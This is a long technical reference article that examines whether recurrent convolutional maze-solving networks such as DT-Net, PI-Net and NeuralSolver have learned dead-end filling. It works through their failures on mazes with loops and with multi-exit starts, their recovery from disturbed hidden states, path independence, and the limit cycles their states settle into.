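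This difference matters because darkening from the tip is, by itself, weak evidence of dead-end filling. An ideal predictor that uses no maze algorithm would produce the same pattern if, at each iteration, it gave every cell the best possible probability based on the part of the image that could have reached that cell so far. The tip of a dead end would go dark at once, and a cell ten steps further back would go dark a few iterations later, when information from the tip reached it. Any accurate network in which information travels at a limited speed will show this pattern to some degree.

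The mouths of long branches are a better place to look. If the side branch of the maze in the diagram were 100 cells long, dead-end filling at full speed would take about 40 iterations to get from the tip to cell x. But x is four steps from both s and t, so within two iterations the ideal predictor could determine that both endpoints lie on the same side of x and that x cannot be on the route. If x stayed bright until the filling reached it, that would be strong evidence for dead-end filling, because the network could have ruled x out much sooner. Erasure from the tip alone could not explain x going dark early.

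Garriga-Alonso's experiment gives good reason to suspect dead-end filling in this type of network, but it was not designed to settle the question. It used one trained network and one maze, and he read the rule from the plots by eye. He did not count how many cells changed at each iteration or alter anything to see what would follow. He presented the result as a small one and described the rule as rough. Later work has found a similar order in a network with a different design.

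### The same order in NeuralSolver

In *NeuralSolver*, Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) built a much smaller recurrent maze solver. Its repeated part is a convolutional LSTM, a layer with learned gates that control how much of each stored number to keep and how much to overwrite. Like DT-Net, it has recall. The version for the standard maze task has about 53,000 weights, compared with DT-Net's 780,000, but it solved all the 59×59 test mazes in each of ten training runs. Bansal and colleagues' design averaged 91% in the same comparison, with large differences between runs.

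The pictures of its hidden state come from a related task, in which the network receives a maze and outputs only the next move (up, down, left or right) from the start towards the goal. This version has 230,000 weights. Esteves and colleagues trained it on images up to 15 pixels wide, and it gave the correct move for every test maze 129 pixels wide.

The original mazes would have made this task trivial, so they moved the start to a random position. This fits the claim by Knutson and colleagues that the original starts are all dead ends, since a dead end offers only one possible move. Unlike DT-Net, this network was therefore trained on mazes whose start can have several exits.

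Esteves and colleagues plotted how far each position's hidden state, rather than its output, still was from its value at the last iteration. A position turns white when its state has stopped changing. In the mazes they show, the dead ends turned white first and the white areas then spread inwards. In one maze 35 pixels wide (33×33 cells, the size Garriga-Alonso used), the positions that had not settled by iteration 90 formed the route between start and goal. Esteves and colleagues concluded that the network appears to run a parallel algorithm that begins with the dead ends.

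This is hard to reconcile with a network that floods the maze from the goal. Positions would then settle in order of their distance from the goal, so a remote dead end would be among the last to settle and the part of the route next to the goal would be among the first. It also seems inconsistent with a network in which every cell keeps collecting information from all directions, because the tip of a dead end would then keep changing until information about the endpoints had reached it.

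Plain erasure does not quite fit either. Under that rule, a cell on the route is open from beginning to end, so its state would have no reason to change. But something must still be happening along the route after the side branches have settled. The two-paint rule can account for this, because junctions on the route stay blank until their side branches are decided. The task may also explain it, since naming a move requires the direction of the goal, which a map of open cells does not contain. The most likely procedure is therefore dead-end filling, followed or accompanied by some kind of message passed along the remaining cells.

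The predicted move often became clear before the whole route did. In one example, the prediction was uncertain until iteration 10, when the state around the start settled, and then became confidently "down". In a maze 61 pixels wide, the network also found the right move without first computing the full route. This is what one would expect from elimination, because if all but one of the exits from the start are dead ends, the remaining exit must be right, however far away the goal is.

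Esteves and colleagues made the same kind of picture for a task in which the network has to move towards a goal in an empty room. The changes spread outwards from the goal in a rounded shape. The network's default answer was "up", and the spreading signal seemed to switch it to "down" when the goal was below the start. So neither this plotting method nor this architecture always produces the dead-end order, which appears when the task has dead ends.

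Esteves and colleagues did not use the progressive loss term, so it cannot be necessary for the maze algorithm. But their evidence for the algorithm is three example mazes, which they interpreted by eye. A plot of when each position stops changing also does not show what that position's state represents. A settled dead end might be marked as closed, or it might no longer be receiving new information.

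### Comparing the steps directly

A stricter test would compare the network's intermediate outputs with the intermediate stages of dead-end filling, cell by cell. Knutson and colleagues credit *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms*, a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, with "some evidence" that DT-Net and dead-end filling agree at these stages, but they do not describe the experiment or give a figure for the agreement. Knutson and colleagues measured 98.8% agreement themselves, but only for the final masks.

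The comparison has to be set up with some care. Simply counting matching pixels would flatter almost any procedure, because walls make up 47% of the cells in a 33×33 maze and are black in every mask. It is better to look only at the open cells off the route. For each such cell $v$, let $R_v$ be the round in which parallel dead-end filling would close it, and let $K_v$ be the iteration after which the network's score difference stays negative. If the network fills dead ends at a steady speed of $c$ cells per iteration, then

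$$K_v \approx \frac{R_v}{c}, \qquad c \le 2.5,$$

apart from a small head start, because the embedding and the output head let the first iteration see a little further. Points for thousands of cells should fall near one straight line. The cells at the mouths of long branches would be the real test, since they have the largest $R_v$, and a network that used the endpoints to rule them out would put them far below the line.

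Even if a network's outputs closely matched the steps of an algorithm, the network might not have learned a version that works on all mazes. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* describes recurrent convolutional networks trained to follow search strategies modelled on classical algorithms. The networks reproduced these strategies on test mazes, but they generalised worse than networks trained only on the final answer, and their performance collapsed on mazes with a different layout of connections.

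To find the mechanism itself, researchers would have to examine the hidden state. If DT-Net fills dead ends, some combination of its 128 channels should record which cells are still open, and some of its weights should be used to count each cell's open neighbours. Researchers could then intervene, for example by forcing the tip of a branch to stay open in that record. If the network fills dead ends, the whole corridor from the tip back to the junction should stay open too. If it instead rules out branches starting at the junction, the intervention should not keep the corridor open.

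Garriga-Alonso's group has since studied the channels and weights of another network in this kind of detail. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partially reverse-engineers a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Some of the network's channels store the direction in which it will push a box from each position.

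## Where do the networks fail, and does dead-end filling fail there too?

On acyclic mazes every correct method gives the same mask, so we can learn little about how DT-Net works from its high scores there. Mazes on which dead-end filling gives a wrong answer are more useful. If a network gives the same wrong answer, cell for cell, it is probably doing something equivalent to filling. If the network fails on a maze that filling solves, that is evidence against this. Knutson and colleagues tested the released DT-Net and PI-Net, without retraining them, on mazes that differed from the training mazes in three ways, and found failures of both kinds.

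### The three changes

Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), in *maze-dataset*, describe the Python library that generated the test mazes. It can reproduce the picture format of the original training mazes, and it lets a user change one property while leaving the others as they were. Knutson and colleagues varied three properties:

- **Size.** They used ten sizes, from 9×9 to 99×99 in steps of ten.
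- **Loops.** They opened extra walls at random. The percolation $p$ is the probability of opening each one, and in training it was 0.
- **Start position.** In training the start was always a dead end. With this restriction off, the library picks the start at random from all the rooms except the goal and the rooms next to it.

A mask counts as correct if it shows any valid path of minimal length, so either route is accepted when a looped maze has two equally short ones. An earlier version of the paper by Knutson and colleagues required an exact match with a single stored solution, which could have penalised a network for choosing the other route. Under both rules, a mask that shows the right route plus a few extra cells counts as wrong.

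### Larger mazes

As the first section described, the networks mostly passed the size test. PI-Net weakened above 59×59, but DT-Net, with 3,000 iterations, solved all 100 mazes at each size. That makes 1,000 mazes without an error, so its true failure rate on this mixture of sizes is probably below about 0.3%. For 99×99 mazes alone, the evidence only rules out a failure rate above about 3%. (These mazes took hours of computing, which is why the samples were small.)

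Dead-end filling could have produced this result. A 99×99 maze has 4,999 open cells, so at two rounds per iteration, even the longest conceivable dead end would take fewer than 2,500 iterations to fill. But a network that flooded the corridors from the start would also have had enough time on all but the most extreme mazes. The test shows that DT-Net's procedure, whatever it is, works reliably across hundreds of junctions, so its failures on other mazes are unlikely to be random errors.

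### How many loops a given percolation creates

The *docs for maze-dataset v1.3.2*, by the library's developers, who publish its code as understanding-search, describe a generator that first builds an acyclic maze by depth-first search. The generator then draws a random number for every pair of neighbouring rooms and opens a passage between them if the number is below $p$. Where a passage already exists, the draw has no effect.

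A 9×9 maze has 5×5 rooms, which form 40 neighbouring pairs. The acyclic maze already has passages between 24 of these pairs, so 16 removable walls remain. Opening any of them creates a loop, because the two rooms were already connected by some other way round. The maze stays acyclic only if all 16 walls stay closed:

$$P(\text{no loop}) = (1-p)^{16}$$

More generally, a maze with $g$ rooms a side has $2g(g-1)$ neighbouring pairs and $g^2-1$ passages, which leaves $(g-1)^2$ removable walls. The exponent therefore grows quickly with the size of the maze.

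| Percolation $p$ | 9×9 (16 walls) | 19×19 (81 walls) | 49×49 (576 walls) | 99×99 (2,401 walls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.4% acyclic | 92.2% | 56.2% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 44.3% | 0.3% | almost none |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 0.02% | almost none | almost none |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | almost none | almost none | almost none |

The same value of $p$ therefore changes a large maze much more than a small one. At $p = 0.01$, most 9×9 mazes have no loop, while a 99×99 maze has 24 extra openings on average.

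### Accuracy on mazes with loops

Both networks' accuracy falls quickly as $p$ rises above 0, and their curves are nearly identical. Dead-end filling's accuracy would fall in the same way, since it solves every acyclic maze and fails on every maze with a loop. Its accuracy on 9×9 mazes would therefore equal the share of acyclic mazes, which is about 85% at $p=0.01$, 19% at $p=0.1$ and 3% at $p=0.2$.

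In the earlier version of their paper, Knutson and colleagues reported that both networks failed on every maze with a loop. If so, the accuracy curves mainly reflect how many mazes in each test set had no loops. Any method that solved mazes without loops and failed on all others would produce the same curves, so the accuracy figures alone are weak evidence for dead-end filling.

Running the networks for longer did not help either. Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net's outputs on these mazes did not change after 30 iterations. A network that was searching correctly and only needed more time to consider the additional routes should have improved. Dead-end filling would also have finished by then on a 9×9 maze.

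The formula is slightly off if the start must also be a dead end, because an extra opening can give a dead end a second exit. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, a maze with loops may then have no valid start. According to notes in the library's code, in understanding-search's *Coverage for maze_dataset/dataset/maze_dataset_config.py* (2025), the generator then either stops with an error or returns fewer mazes than requested. An acyclic maze always has dead ends, so only mazes with loops are dropped, and the test set has somewhat fewer loops than the formula predicts.

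The effect is small at low $p$ but large in very open mazes. A dead-end room in the middle of the grid has three removable walls, so it remains a dead end with probability $(1-p)^3$, which is 73% at $p=0.1$ and 0.1% at $p=0.9$. A dead end in a corner has one removable wall, so it remains a dead end 10% of the time at $p=0.9$. The remaining dead-end starts in very open mazes are therefore mostly in corners, and results at high $p$ apply to a rather unusual kind of maze.

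### What the masks look like

The masks are much better evidence than the accuracy figures. In the examples that Knutson and colleagues show, DT-Net removes the dead ends and leaves the loops in the mask, rather than picking one side of a loop or returning a blank or scrambled picture. Dead-end filling characteristically makes the same mistake, and this similarity led Knutson and colleagues to compare the two systematically.

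PI-Net's masks look similar, but some segments of white pixels are missing, mostly when the maze is large or has many loops. Knutson and colleagues take this as a sign that PI-Net learned to approximate dead-end filling less successfully than DT-Net did.

The gaps are a problem for that view. Suppose PI-Net erased cells by the filling rule and closed one cell of a loop by mistake. The cells on either side of the gap would then be dead ends, so the rule would erase them too, and it would continue until it reached a junction or an endpoint on each side. The only stable gaps would be whole corridors between such points. If PI-Net's gaps end anywhere else, dead-end filling would not stop at its final mask.

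PI-Net's two scores for each of these cells may be nearly equal. Its training mazes had no loops, so nothing in training determined what scores a loop cell should get. With nearly equal scores, small disturbances could turn some pixels white and others black. If this is right, the difference between the scores should be close to zero along the loops and far from zero elsewhere.

The two-paint rule in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* would leave loops blank, so their colour in the mask would depend on what colour the output head gives a blank cell. DT-Net turns loops white very consistently. Plain erasure predicts this directly, but the two-paint rule predicts it only if blank cells count as white. PI-Net's patchy loops look more like cells that have stayed blank. Neither network is the one that Garriga-Alonso trained and plotted, so his rule could still be right for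 his own network.

### The comparison on 143,000 mazes

To measure the resemblance, Knutson and colleagues wrote a program for dead-end filling, ran it on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolations, and compared its masks with the networks'. Two masks counted as agreeing only if they were identical, whether or not they were correct. DT-Net agreed with the program on 98.8% of the mazes, which leaves about 1,700 disagreements. PI-Net's agreement was low, but this measure understates its resemblance to the program, since a mask with one small gap counts as a complete mismatch.

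The 98.8% includes acyclic mazes, on which any correct solver would agree with dead-end filling. Suppose that a share $a$ of the sample is acyclic and that DT-Net agrees on all of those mazes. Its agreement on the looped mazes is then

$$1-\frac{0.012}{1-a}.$$

DT-Net's agreement with filling on looped mazes is at least 97.6% if half the sample is acyclic, 94% if four fifths are, and 88% if nine tenths are. So the agreement is high unless looped mazes were rare, and they can hardly have been rare in a sample that varied both size and percolation. At $p=0.1$, for example, only about one 19×19 maze in 5,000 is acyclic. If mazes with at least that size and percolation made up a fifth of the sample, DT-Net's agreement on looped mazes was about 94% or higher. A perfect shortest-path solver would agree with filling only on the acyclic mazes, so it could match DT-Net's overall agreement of 98.8%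 only if 98.8% of the sample were acyclic.

Knutson and colleagues also broke the agreement down by maze size and percolation. They describe DT-Net's agreement with dead-end filling as near perfect and find that PI-Net departs from filling mainly on large mazes and those with many loops. DT-Net's average agreement is 98.8%, but it could still be much lower on some mazes. If all the disagreements fell within one twentieth of the sample, agreement there would be 76%.

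Some looped mazes are better evidence than others. A very open maze has few dead ends, so dead-end filling returns almost the whole maze, and a network that copied every open cell into its mask would often agree with it. The best test mazes have many loops and many dead ends. At $p=0.1$, 81% of 9×9 mazes have a loop, and between 73% and 90% of the original dead ends survive, depending on where they are. High agreement on these mazes would be hard to get by copying, because the network would have to erase the dead-end corridors and keep the loops.

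### Which other methods this rules out

The twelve-cell example from the section on dead-end filling shows how the possible methods differ. Its shortest route is s–a–b–t, a detour runs through e and f, and the loop g–h–i–j branches off the route at b.

| Method | Cells left in the mask |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, then tracing the route back | s, a, b, t |
| Keeping every cell on some route that never visits a cell twice | s, a, b, t, e, f |
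| Dead-end filling | s, a, b, t, e, f, g, h, i, j |
| Signals from the endpoints | s, a, b, t, e, f, g, h, i, j |

A mask with the detour but not the attached loop would suggest that the network had learned to find every possible route. Only the attached loop distinguishes that method from filling. Such loops should be common in a large random sample, since opening a wall between two rooms of the same side branch creates one. DT-Net's exact agreement with filling is therefore strong evidence against the first two methods.

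The signal procedure keeps the same cells as dead-end filling in every connected maze. All the mazes in the comparison were connected, so comparing more final masks could not distinguish the two procedures, and the 98.8% figure is not evidence against the signal procedure. The figure is strong evidence of what DT-Net computes, but much weaker evidence of the steps it takes. The evidence for those steps comes from the intermediate outputs in the previous section.

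In their earlier version, Knutson and colleagues note that the networks learned to find the *unique* path through a maze, so the task becomes ill-posed once a loop allows several. This is a reasonable defence of the networks when there is a detour between the start and the goal, because nothing in the training data shows whether to mark one route or all of them. It doesn't cover mazes with only an attached loop, which still have just one route that never visits a cell twice, and a person would easily recognise it. Dead-end filling gets these mazes wrong, and by the comparison above, DT-Net nearly always does too.

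### Starts with several exits

The third change is the best evidence that DT-Net has not learned dead-end filling exactly. These mazes are acyclic, but the start can have up to four open neighbours instead of one. Dead-end filling would still score 100%, because it solves every acyclic maze, wherever the endpoints are.

On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. With 100 mazes per test, the uncertainty is about nine percentage points for DT-Net and five for PI-Net, so both drops are real and DT-Net's is clearly larger. The change to the mazes looks much milder than making them ten times as wide, which DT-Net handled without an error.

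The 0.72 accuracy also understates how often DT-Net fails when the start has several exits, because the library may still pick a dead end by chance after the restriction is removed. Knutson and colleagues split the results by the start's number of open neighbours and found that accuracy was 1.0 with one neighbour and fell with each additional one. All of DT-Net's failures therefore came from starts with more than one open neighbour. If a quarter of the starts were dead ends, for instance, DT-Net failed on 37% of the rest. It still solved many of those mazes, so it can't be following a rule that always fails when the start has a second exit.

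The share of failures hardly changed as the mazes grew, which suggests that the risk of failure doesn't build up room by room. A 99×99 maze has 2,500 rooms, a hundred times as many as a 9×9 maze. If every room added its own small risk of an error, and those risks together lowered accuracy to 0.72 on the small mazes, accuracy on the large ones would be about $0.72^{100}$, practically zero. A fault that occurs only at the start would not become more common in larger mazes, because every maze has one start.

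A 9×9 maze has 24 passages, each with two ends, so its 25 rooms have 48/25 = 1.92 exits on average, 0.92 more than a dead end. In a 99×99 maze, the average is 1.9992, or 0.9992 more. If each extra exit at the start adds a fixed risk of failure, the failure rate should rise only slightly between these sizes, from 28% to around 30%. The risk per extra exit would have to be about 30% or a little more for DT-Net, and about 7% for PI-Net. This is only a rough model, but it accounts for both the decline with each added neighbour and the lack of a clear decline with size.

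The positions of the errors mostly fit as well. In the 9×9 examples, the mistakes are often in the start cell or right beside it. But Knutson and colleagues found that while some masks were wrong by only one or two pixels, others lacked large parts of the route. They saw no clear difference between the solved and unsolved mazes.

### What DT-Net may have learned about the start

DT-Net had to learn that the start is an exception to the erasing rule, and it had to learn this from mazes in which the start was always a dead end. Several different exceptions would have worked equally well in training. A small maze shows how they come apart:

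```
  z --- y --- x --- s --- a --- b --- t
```

The start s has two exits. The one towards x leads to a dead end.

| Exception for the start | Mask in this maze |
|---|---|
| Always keep the start open | s, a, b, t (correct) |
| Keep the start and every open cell beside it | s, a, b, t, x |
| Mark the start as on the route and spread the mark through every exit | s, a, b, t, x (and about half of a longer branch) |
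| Keep the start open only if the image shows walls on three sides of it | t |

When the start is a dead end, each exception keeps the start and the single cell next to it, so the training mazes couldn't have favoured the correct exception.

The last exception fails because recall supplies the original image, in which the start still has an open cell on both sides even after filling has closed x. The rule would then treat s as an ordinary cell with one open neighbour and close it. If the rest of the network was filling dead ends correctly, a would then become a dead end, then b, and filling could remove the whole route. The second exception would cause a much smaller error, because a single extra cell at the mouth of a side branch would not lead to further errors.

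DT-Net cannot have learned any of the three wrong exceptions literally, because each would fail on every maze whose start has several exits. The very small errors are also evidence against a clean rule, because a maze cell is a block of four pixels and a rule that kept or erased whole cells could not be wrong by just one or two pixels. More likely, the network adds up many pieces of evidence into a score for each pixel, and an extra opening beside the start pushes some of the scores in the wrong direction, enough to change the answer in some mazes but not in others.

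The third exception is the closest to Garriga-Alonso's two-paint rule, in which the start is positive from the beginning. If paint regularly leaked through the wrong exits, the errors in large mazes should often be long white stubs that lead away from the start. The 9×9 examples can't show whether this happens, because most of their side branches are short. Counting the wrongly white cells in 99×99 mazes would be a better test.

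PI-Net handled the new starts much better than DT-Net but matched the filling program much less often on looped mazes. This suggests that the two networks didn't simply learn dead-end filling to different degrees, because then DT-Net, which was closer to the program on looped mazes, should also have been closer on the new starts. Both networks learned from the same set of mazes, so the differences must come from their designs, their training methods or chance. Knutson and colleagues tested one released copy of each, and other training runs of the same design might make different mistakes.

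They answer "Partially" to the question of whether the networks learn an algorithm, and they say that the results from the new starts suggest DT-Net has not learned dead-end filling. Elsewhere in the paper they write that it has learned to emulate the method, at least when the start is a dead end. In a January 2026 summary, Knutson and colleagues write only that at least one network "may have learned a dead-end filling heuristic". Part of the difficulty is that they define learning an algorithm as learning a correct, interpretable procedure that scales to harder problems. If looped mazes count as harder problems, even a perfect copy of dead-end filling would not qualify.

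The two sets of results are compatible if DT-Net learned the erasing rule well for ordinary cells but learned an unreliable exception for the start. DT-Net's failures did not become much more common as the mazes grew from 25 rooms to 2,500, which suggests that it learned a rule with an unreliable exception rather than a loose collection of shortcuts that happened to suit the training mazes. Such a collection would probably fail in more places in a larger maze.

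This explanation could be tested by swapping the red and green squares in the acyclic mazes that DT-Net gets wrong and whose goal is a dead end. The correct mask would stay the same, but the endpoint with several exits would now have the goal's colour. Knutson and colleagues describe a restriction on the start in training but none on the goal, so the networks have presumably seen many goals with several exits. If DT-Net then solves most of the swapped mazes, it has learned an exception for endpoints with several exits but applies it only to the goal's colour. If it still fails, the fault is more general, and the explanation based on dead-end starts is probably wrong.

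## What happens when the network keeps running or its state is disturbed?

Dead-end filling and signals sent from the endpoints keep the same cells in every connected maze, so the finished masks don't show which method a network used. The two methods can react differently if someone disturbs the computation partway through. For instance, plain dead-end filling never reopens a cell, so it can't undo a wrong erasure on the route. Bansal and colleagues disturbed their maze networks in four ways. The networks with recall, which receive the maze image again at every iteration, recovered from all four disturbances, and plain dead-end filling cannot explain one of those recoveries.

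### The four disturbances

All four tests used 13×13 mazes, which have 97 open cells.

- **Noise.** After the first iteration, Bansal and colleagues added a random number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to every number in the hidden state.
- **Zeros.** They replaced the whole state with zeros after 50 iterations, when the network had already solved the maze.
- **Moved goal.** After 50 iterations they kept the state but changed the image, moving the goal two steps closer to the start.
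- **Swapped state.** They replaced the state with one taken from 50 iterations on a different maze.

The appendix gives the average number of iterations to a solution and the best accuracy for three of the tests.

| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | Swapped state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Recall and progressive loss | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

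Networks without recall scored 0% in all three. The only result for the moved goal is an accuracy curve, which shows the networks with recall solving the new maze within very few iterations.

The noise test is the least informative about the algorithm. The noise is added after one iteration, when the network has done little work that it could destroy. Noise could still make plain erasure fail by wrongly marking a route cell as filled, but the state holds hundreds of numbers for each cell, so the network may average out the noise.

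The appendix gives two different times for replacing the state with zeros, after 50 iterations and at the first iteration. The difference hardly matters, because each iteration depends only on the state and the image, so the network behaves the same way after the state is set to zeros, whenever that happens. The network trained with progressive loss needed 22.5 iterations from zeros and 22.1 from its normal starting state, so the embedding gives it almost no head start.

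Dead-end filling can start from zeros if the network records which cells it has filled. Zeros then mean that it has filled nothing yet, and recall supplies the walls. If the network instead recorded which cells are open, with zero for closed, plain erasure would start with every cell closed and change nothing.

Filling also handles the moved goal easily. Suppose the finished route is s–a–b–c–t and the goal moves from t to b. Cell t is now an ordinary cell with one open neighbour, so it closes, and c closes in the next round. A network working at full speed could do this in about one iteration. Moving the goal into a side branch would have been a harder test, because the network would already have filled that branch. Plain erasure could not reopen the branch and would then erase the old route backwards from the old goal.

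### Why plain erasure cannot recover from a swapped state

Bansal and colleagues gave the network the image of maze A and the finished state from maze B to see which maze it would solve. A network without recall can only output the solution to B, but the one with recall and progressive loss solved A essentially every time, after 28.8 iterations on average.

The rest of this argument, including the proof below, is this reference's own reasoning and does not come from the papers. The finished state of B marks every cell off B's route as filled, and most of A's route usually lies among those cells. Take a corridor in maze A in which the old state wrongly marks b and c as filled:

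```
  s --- a --- [b] --- [c] --- t
```

Under plain erasure, b and c stay closed. Cell a then has only one open neighbour and closes too, leaving only the endpoints open. A looser rule might reopen any cell that has two open neighbours, but b and c have one each, and the cells in the middle of a longer filled stretch have none. Plain erasure would therefore fail on nearly every swapped maze.

Signals from the endpoints can repair such a state, provided that the network keeps recomputing them. (If a signal stayed on permanently once it had passed, false signals left over from maze B would never disappear.) Let $m^{(k)}_{v\to w}$ be 1 if, after $k$ updates, a signal is passing from cell $v$ to its neighbour $w$. The recomputed version is

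$$m^{(k+1)}_{v\to w}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v \text{ is an endpoint,}\\ 1 & \text{if } m^{(k)}_{u\to v}=1 \text{ for some neighbour } u\neq w \text{ of } v,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Define the depth of a signal from $v$ to $w$ as the number of cells on the longest walk that begins at $v$, leads away from $w$ and never turns back. In an acyclic maze this is always finite. After $k$ updates, every signal of depth $k$ or less is correct, whatever the state was at the beginning:

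1. A signal of depth 1 comes from a cell whose only neighbour is $w$. The rule consults no earlier signals there, only whether the cell is an endpoint, and recall supplies that. The signal is correct after one update and stays correct.
2. A signal of greater depth depends only on signals that are at least one cell less deep. Once those are correct, the next update corrects this one too.

A walk of this kind in a 13×13 maze has at most 97 cells, so at two and a half cells per iteration every error would be gone within 39 iterations. Loops do not prevent the repair either, because a false signal could persist only by circulating around a loop, and in a connected maze genuine signals already travel around every loop in both directions.

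This is consistent with DT-Net using dead-end filling, because the signal rule can be rewritten as dead-end filling with a direction attached to each mark. Let $n_{v\to w} = 1 - m_{v\to w}$, which is 1 when there is no endpoint on $v$'s side. Under the same rule, $n_{v\to w}$ is 1 if $v$ is not an endpoint and $n_{u\to v}$ is 1 for every other neighbour $u$. A dead end meets this condition at once, and a junction meets it when the marks coming in from all its corridors but one are 1. If every $n$ starts at 0, the dead ends fill from their tips inward, just as in plain erasure. If every $n$ starts at 1, the first changes spread outward from the endpoints.

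The recovery is compatible with the order in which dead ends disappear during a normal run, but it rules out a network that only keeps one permanent "filled" mark for each cell. The two-paint rule in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* has the same gap, since it covers when to paint a blank cell but not when to repaint a painted one.

The recovery times fit the directed version. In a normal run, the network only has to correct the side branches, because the route counts as open from the beginning. After a swap, it also has to undo false marks along the route, which takes longer on longer routes. DT-Net's design needed 6.7 more iterations after a swap than in an undisturbed run.

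A network that detected the mismatch, cleared its state and started again would also be slower, though. The bit-string parity task provides weak evidence against this explanation. Bansal and colleagues flipped one input bit after the network had finished a 48-bit string. Recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit's position moved later in the string, because fewer outputs had to change. A network that started again should have taken about the same time wherever the flip was. The equivalent test for mazes would be to plot recovery time after a swap against route length.

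Progressive loss seems to make the repair faster and more reliable, even though training never included a state from the wrong maze. Networks with recall alone needed 10 to 12 extra iterations after each of the three disturbances and did not always recover. Training a network to continue from half-finished states of the right maze apparently also helps it recover from wrong states.

### Path independence

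Anil and colleagues used the swapped-state test to measure path independence, their term for long-run behaviour that does not depend on the starting state. They run the network on a maze, then run it on the same maze again, starting from the final state it reached on a different maze. The asymptotic alignment score is the cosine similarity between the final states of these two runs, averaged over many mazes. A score of 1 means that the starting state did not affect the direction of the final state.

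They then searched for the worst possible starting states, using an optimizer that adjusted the state to push the two results apart. On 500 mazes of size 13×13, one network had an alignment score of 1.00 and solved every maze, both before and after the search. A second network had a score of 0.32 and solved 87% of the mazes from its usual start, but the search lowered its score to 0.09 and its accuracy to zero.

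Both networks had recall, so recall does not guarantee path independence. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) similarly concludes that whether a transformer that repeats its layers has stable fixed points also depends on where the input re-enters the block and how the network rescales its state. Anil and colleagues' weaker network was trained with only 8 repetitions of its block, compared with 32 for the stronger one, which may have mattered too.

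In Anil and colleagues' maze networks, higher alignment scores went with higher accuracy when the networks ran for long enough. This correlation could be a coincidence of good training, so they also tested the link by changing how networks were trained, though only on the parity task. Starting half of the training examples from random states raised both alignment and accuracy on longer strings, while penalizing alignment lowered both.

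Plain erasure is not path independent, because once every cell is marked as filled, the state never changes. The recomputed signals are path independent on every connected maze. A network that had learned the repairable form of dead-end filling would therefore be path independent, but many other procedures are too.

### Where the iterations end

An ideal dead-end filler would stop changing once it had solved the maze. Bansal and colleagues measured how far the hidden state moved at each iteration. The movement exploded in networks without recall, but it shrank in networks with recall, even when their input was random noise instead of a maze. They concluded that networks with recall converge to fixed points. But the movement may level off above zero, and a small remainder is easy to miss on a plot that also includes exploding networks.

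Knutson and colleagues looked at a much later stretch. They ran DT-Net and PI-Net on 100 mazes of each size, all acyclic and with dead-end starts, and examined iterations 3,001 to 3,400. Their first tool was the residual, the distance between one hidden state and the next:

$$r_j = \lVert u_{j+1} - u_j \rVert_2.$$

Here $u_j$ is the hidden state after $j$ iterations. At a fixed point the residual is zero. For one 19×19 maze, DT-Net's residual settled at a constant value above zero. A constant residual could mean that the state was drifting steadily, circling at constant speed, or jumping back and forth. A projection onto the three directions in which the states varied most showed that the state was jumping between two points.

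To classify hundreds of runs without inspecting each by eye, Knutson and colleagues used Betti numbers, which describe the shape of a set of points. They treated each of the 400 states as a point and connected any two that were closer than some distance $\epsilon$. The number $B_0$ counts the separate clusters, and $B_1$ counts the loops that enclose a hole. Both depend on $\epsilon$, so they counted only the clusters and loops that persisted over a wide enough range of distances. A fixed point gives one cluster and no loop, written $[B_0, B_1] = [1, 0]$. Alternation between two points gives $[2, 0]$.

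| How DT-Net's runs ended | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point [1, 0] | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One loop [1, 1] | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two points [2, 0] | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Two loops [2, 2] | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two clusters, one loop [2, 1] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every ending except the first is a limit cycle, in which the network keeps revisiting a set of states. In a two-loop cycle, the state jumps between two separate rings and moves a little way round each. DT-Net reached a fixed point on only 15 mazes, all of the size it had trained on.

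Size alone could explain why none of the larger mazes settled. If alternation can start independently in any part of a maze, and 15% of mazes with 25 rooms show no alternation, then mazes with four times as many rooms should show none only about $0.15^4$, or 0.05%, of the time.

PI-Net's state settled to within 0.01 on every maze. Its training and its solver, Broyden's method, both aim at fixed points, and the solver can find a fixed point that ordinary iteration would circle forever. Anil and colleagues had already seen this in a related network of theirs, which entered limit cycles under ordinary iteration on a considerable number of mazes where Broyden's method ended elsewhere. The network still gave correct answers, and the steps within the cycles were small, between 0.5% and 1.5% of the length of the state vector. The difference between DT-Net and PI-Net may therefore come partly from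 how researchers run them.

Alternation is probably not a by-product of solving mazes from the dead ends inward. Esteves and colleagues compared each hidden state of their network with the final one, and their pictures show the settled area growing steadily. If the state had alternated by a visible amount, positions would have flickered between settled and unsettled.

### How the state can alternate while the route stays the same

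A one-number example shows how alternation arises. Repeatedly replacing $z$ with $1 - z$, starting from 0.2, gives 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and so on. Each step jumps over the fixed point at 0.5. More generally, if each step multiplies the difference from a fixed point by a number between −1 and 0, the jumps die away. If the factor is below −1, they grow until something else in the network limits them.

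A factor very slightly above −1 is hard to distinguish from true alternation. At −0.9999, for instance, 74% of the original jump would remain after 3,000 iterations, and it would shrink by only about 4% over the next 400. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) raises the possibility that slow decay could be mistaken for lasting oscillation in recurrent reasoning models generally. The orbits and oscillations that several studies have found in these models may help with the computation, or they may be a leftover that fades slowly after everything else has converged.

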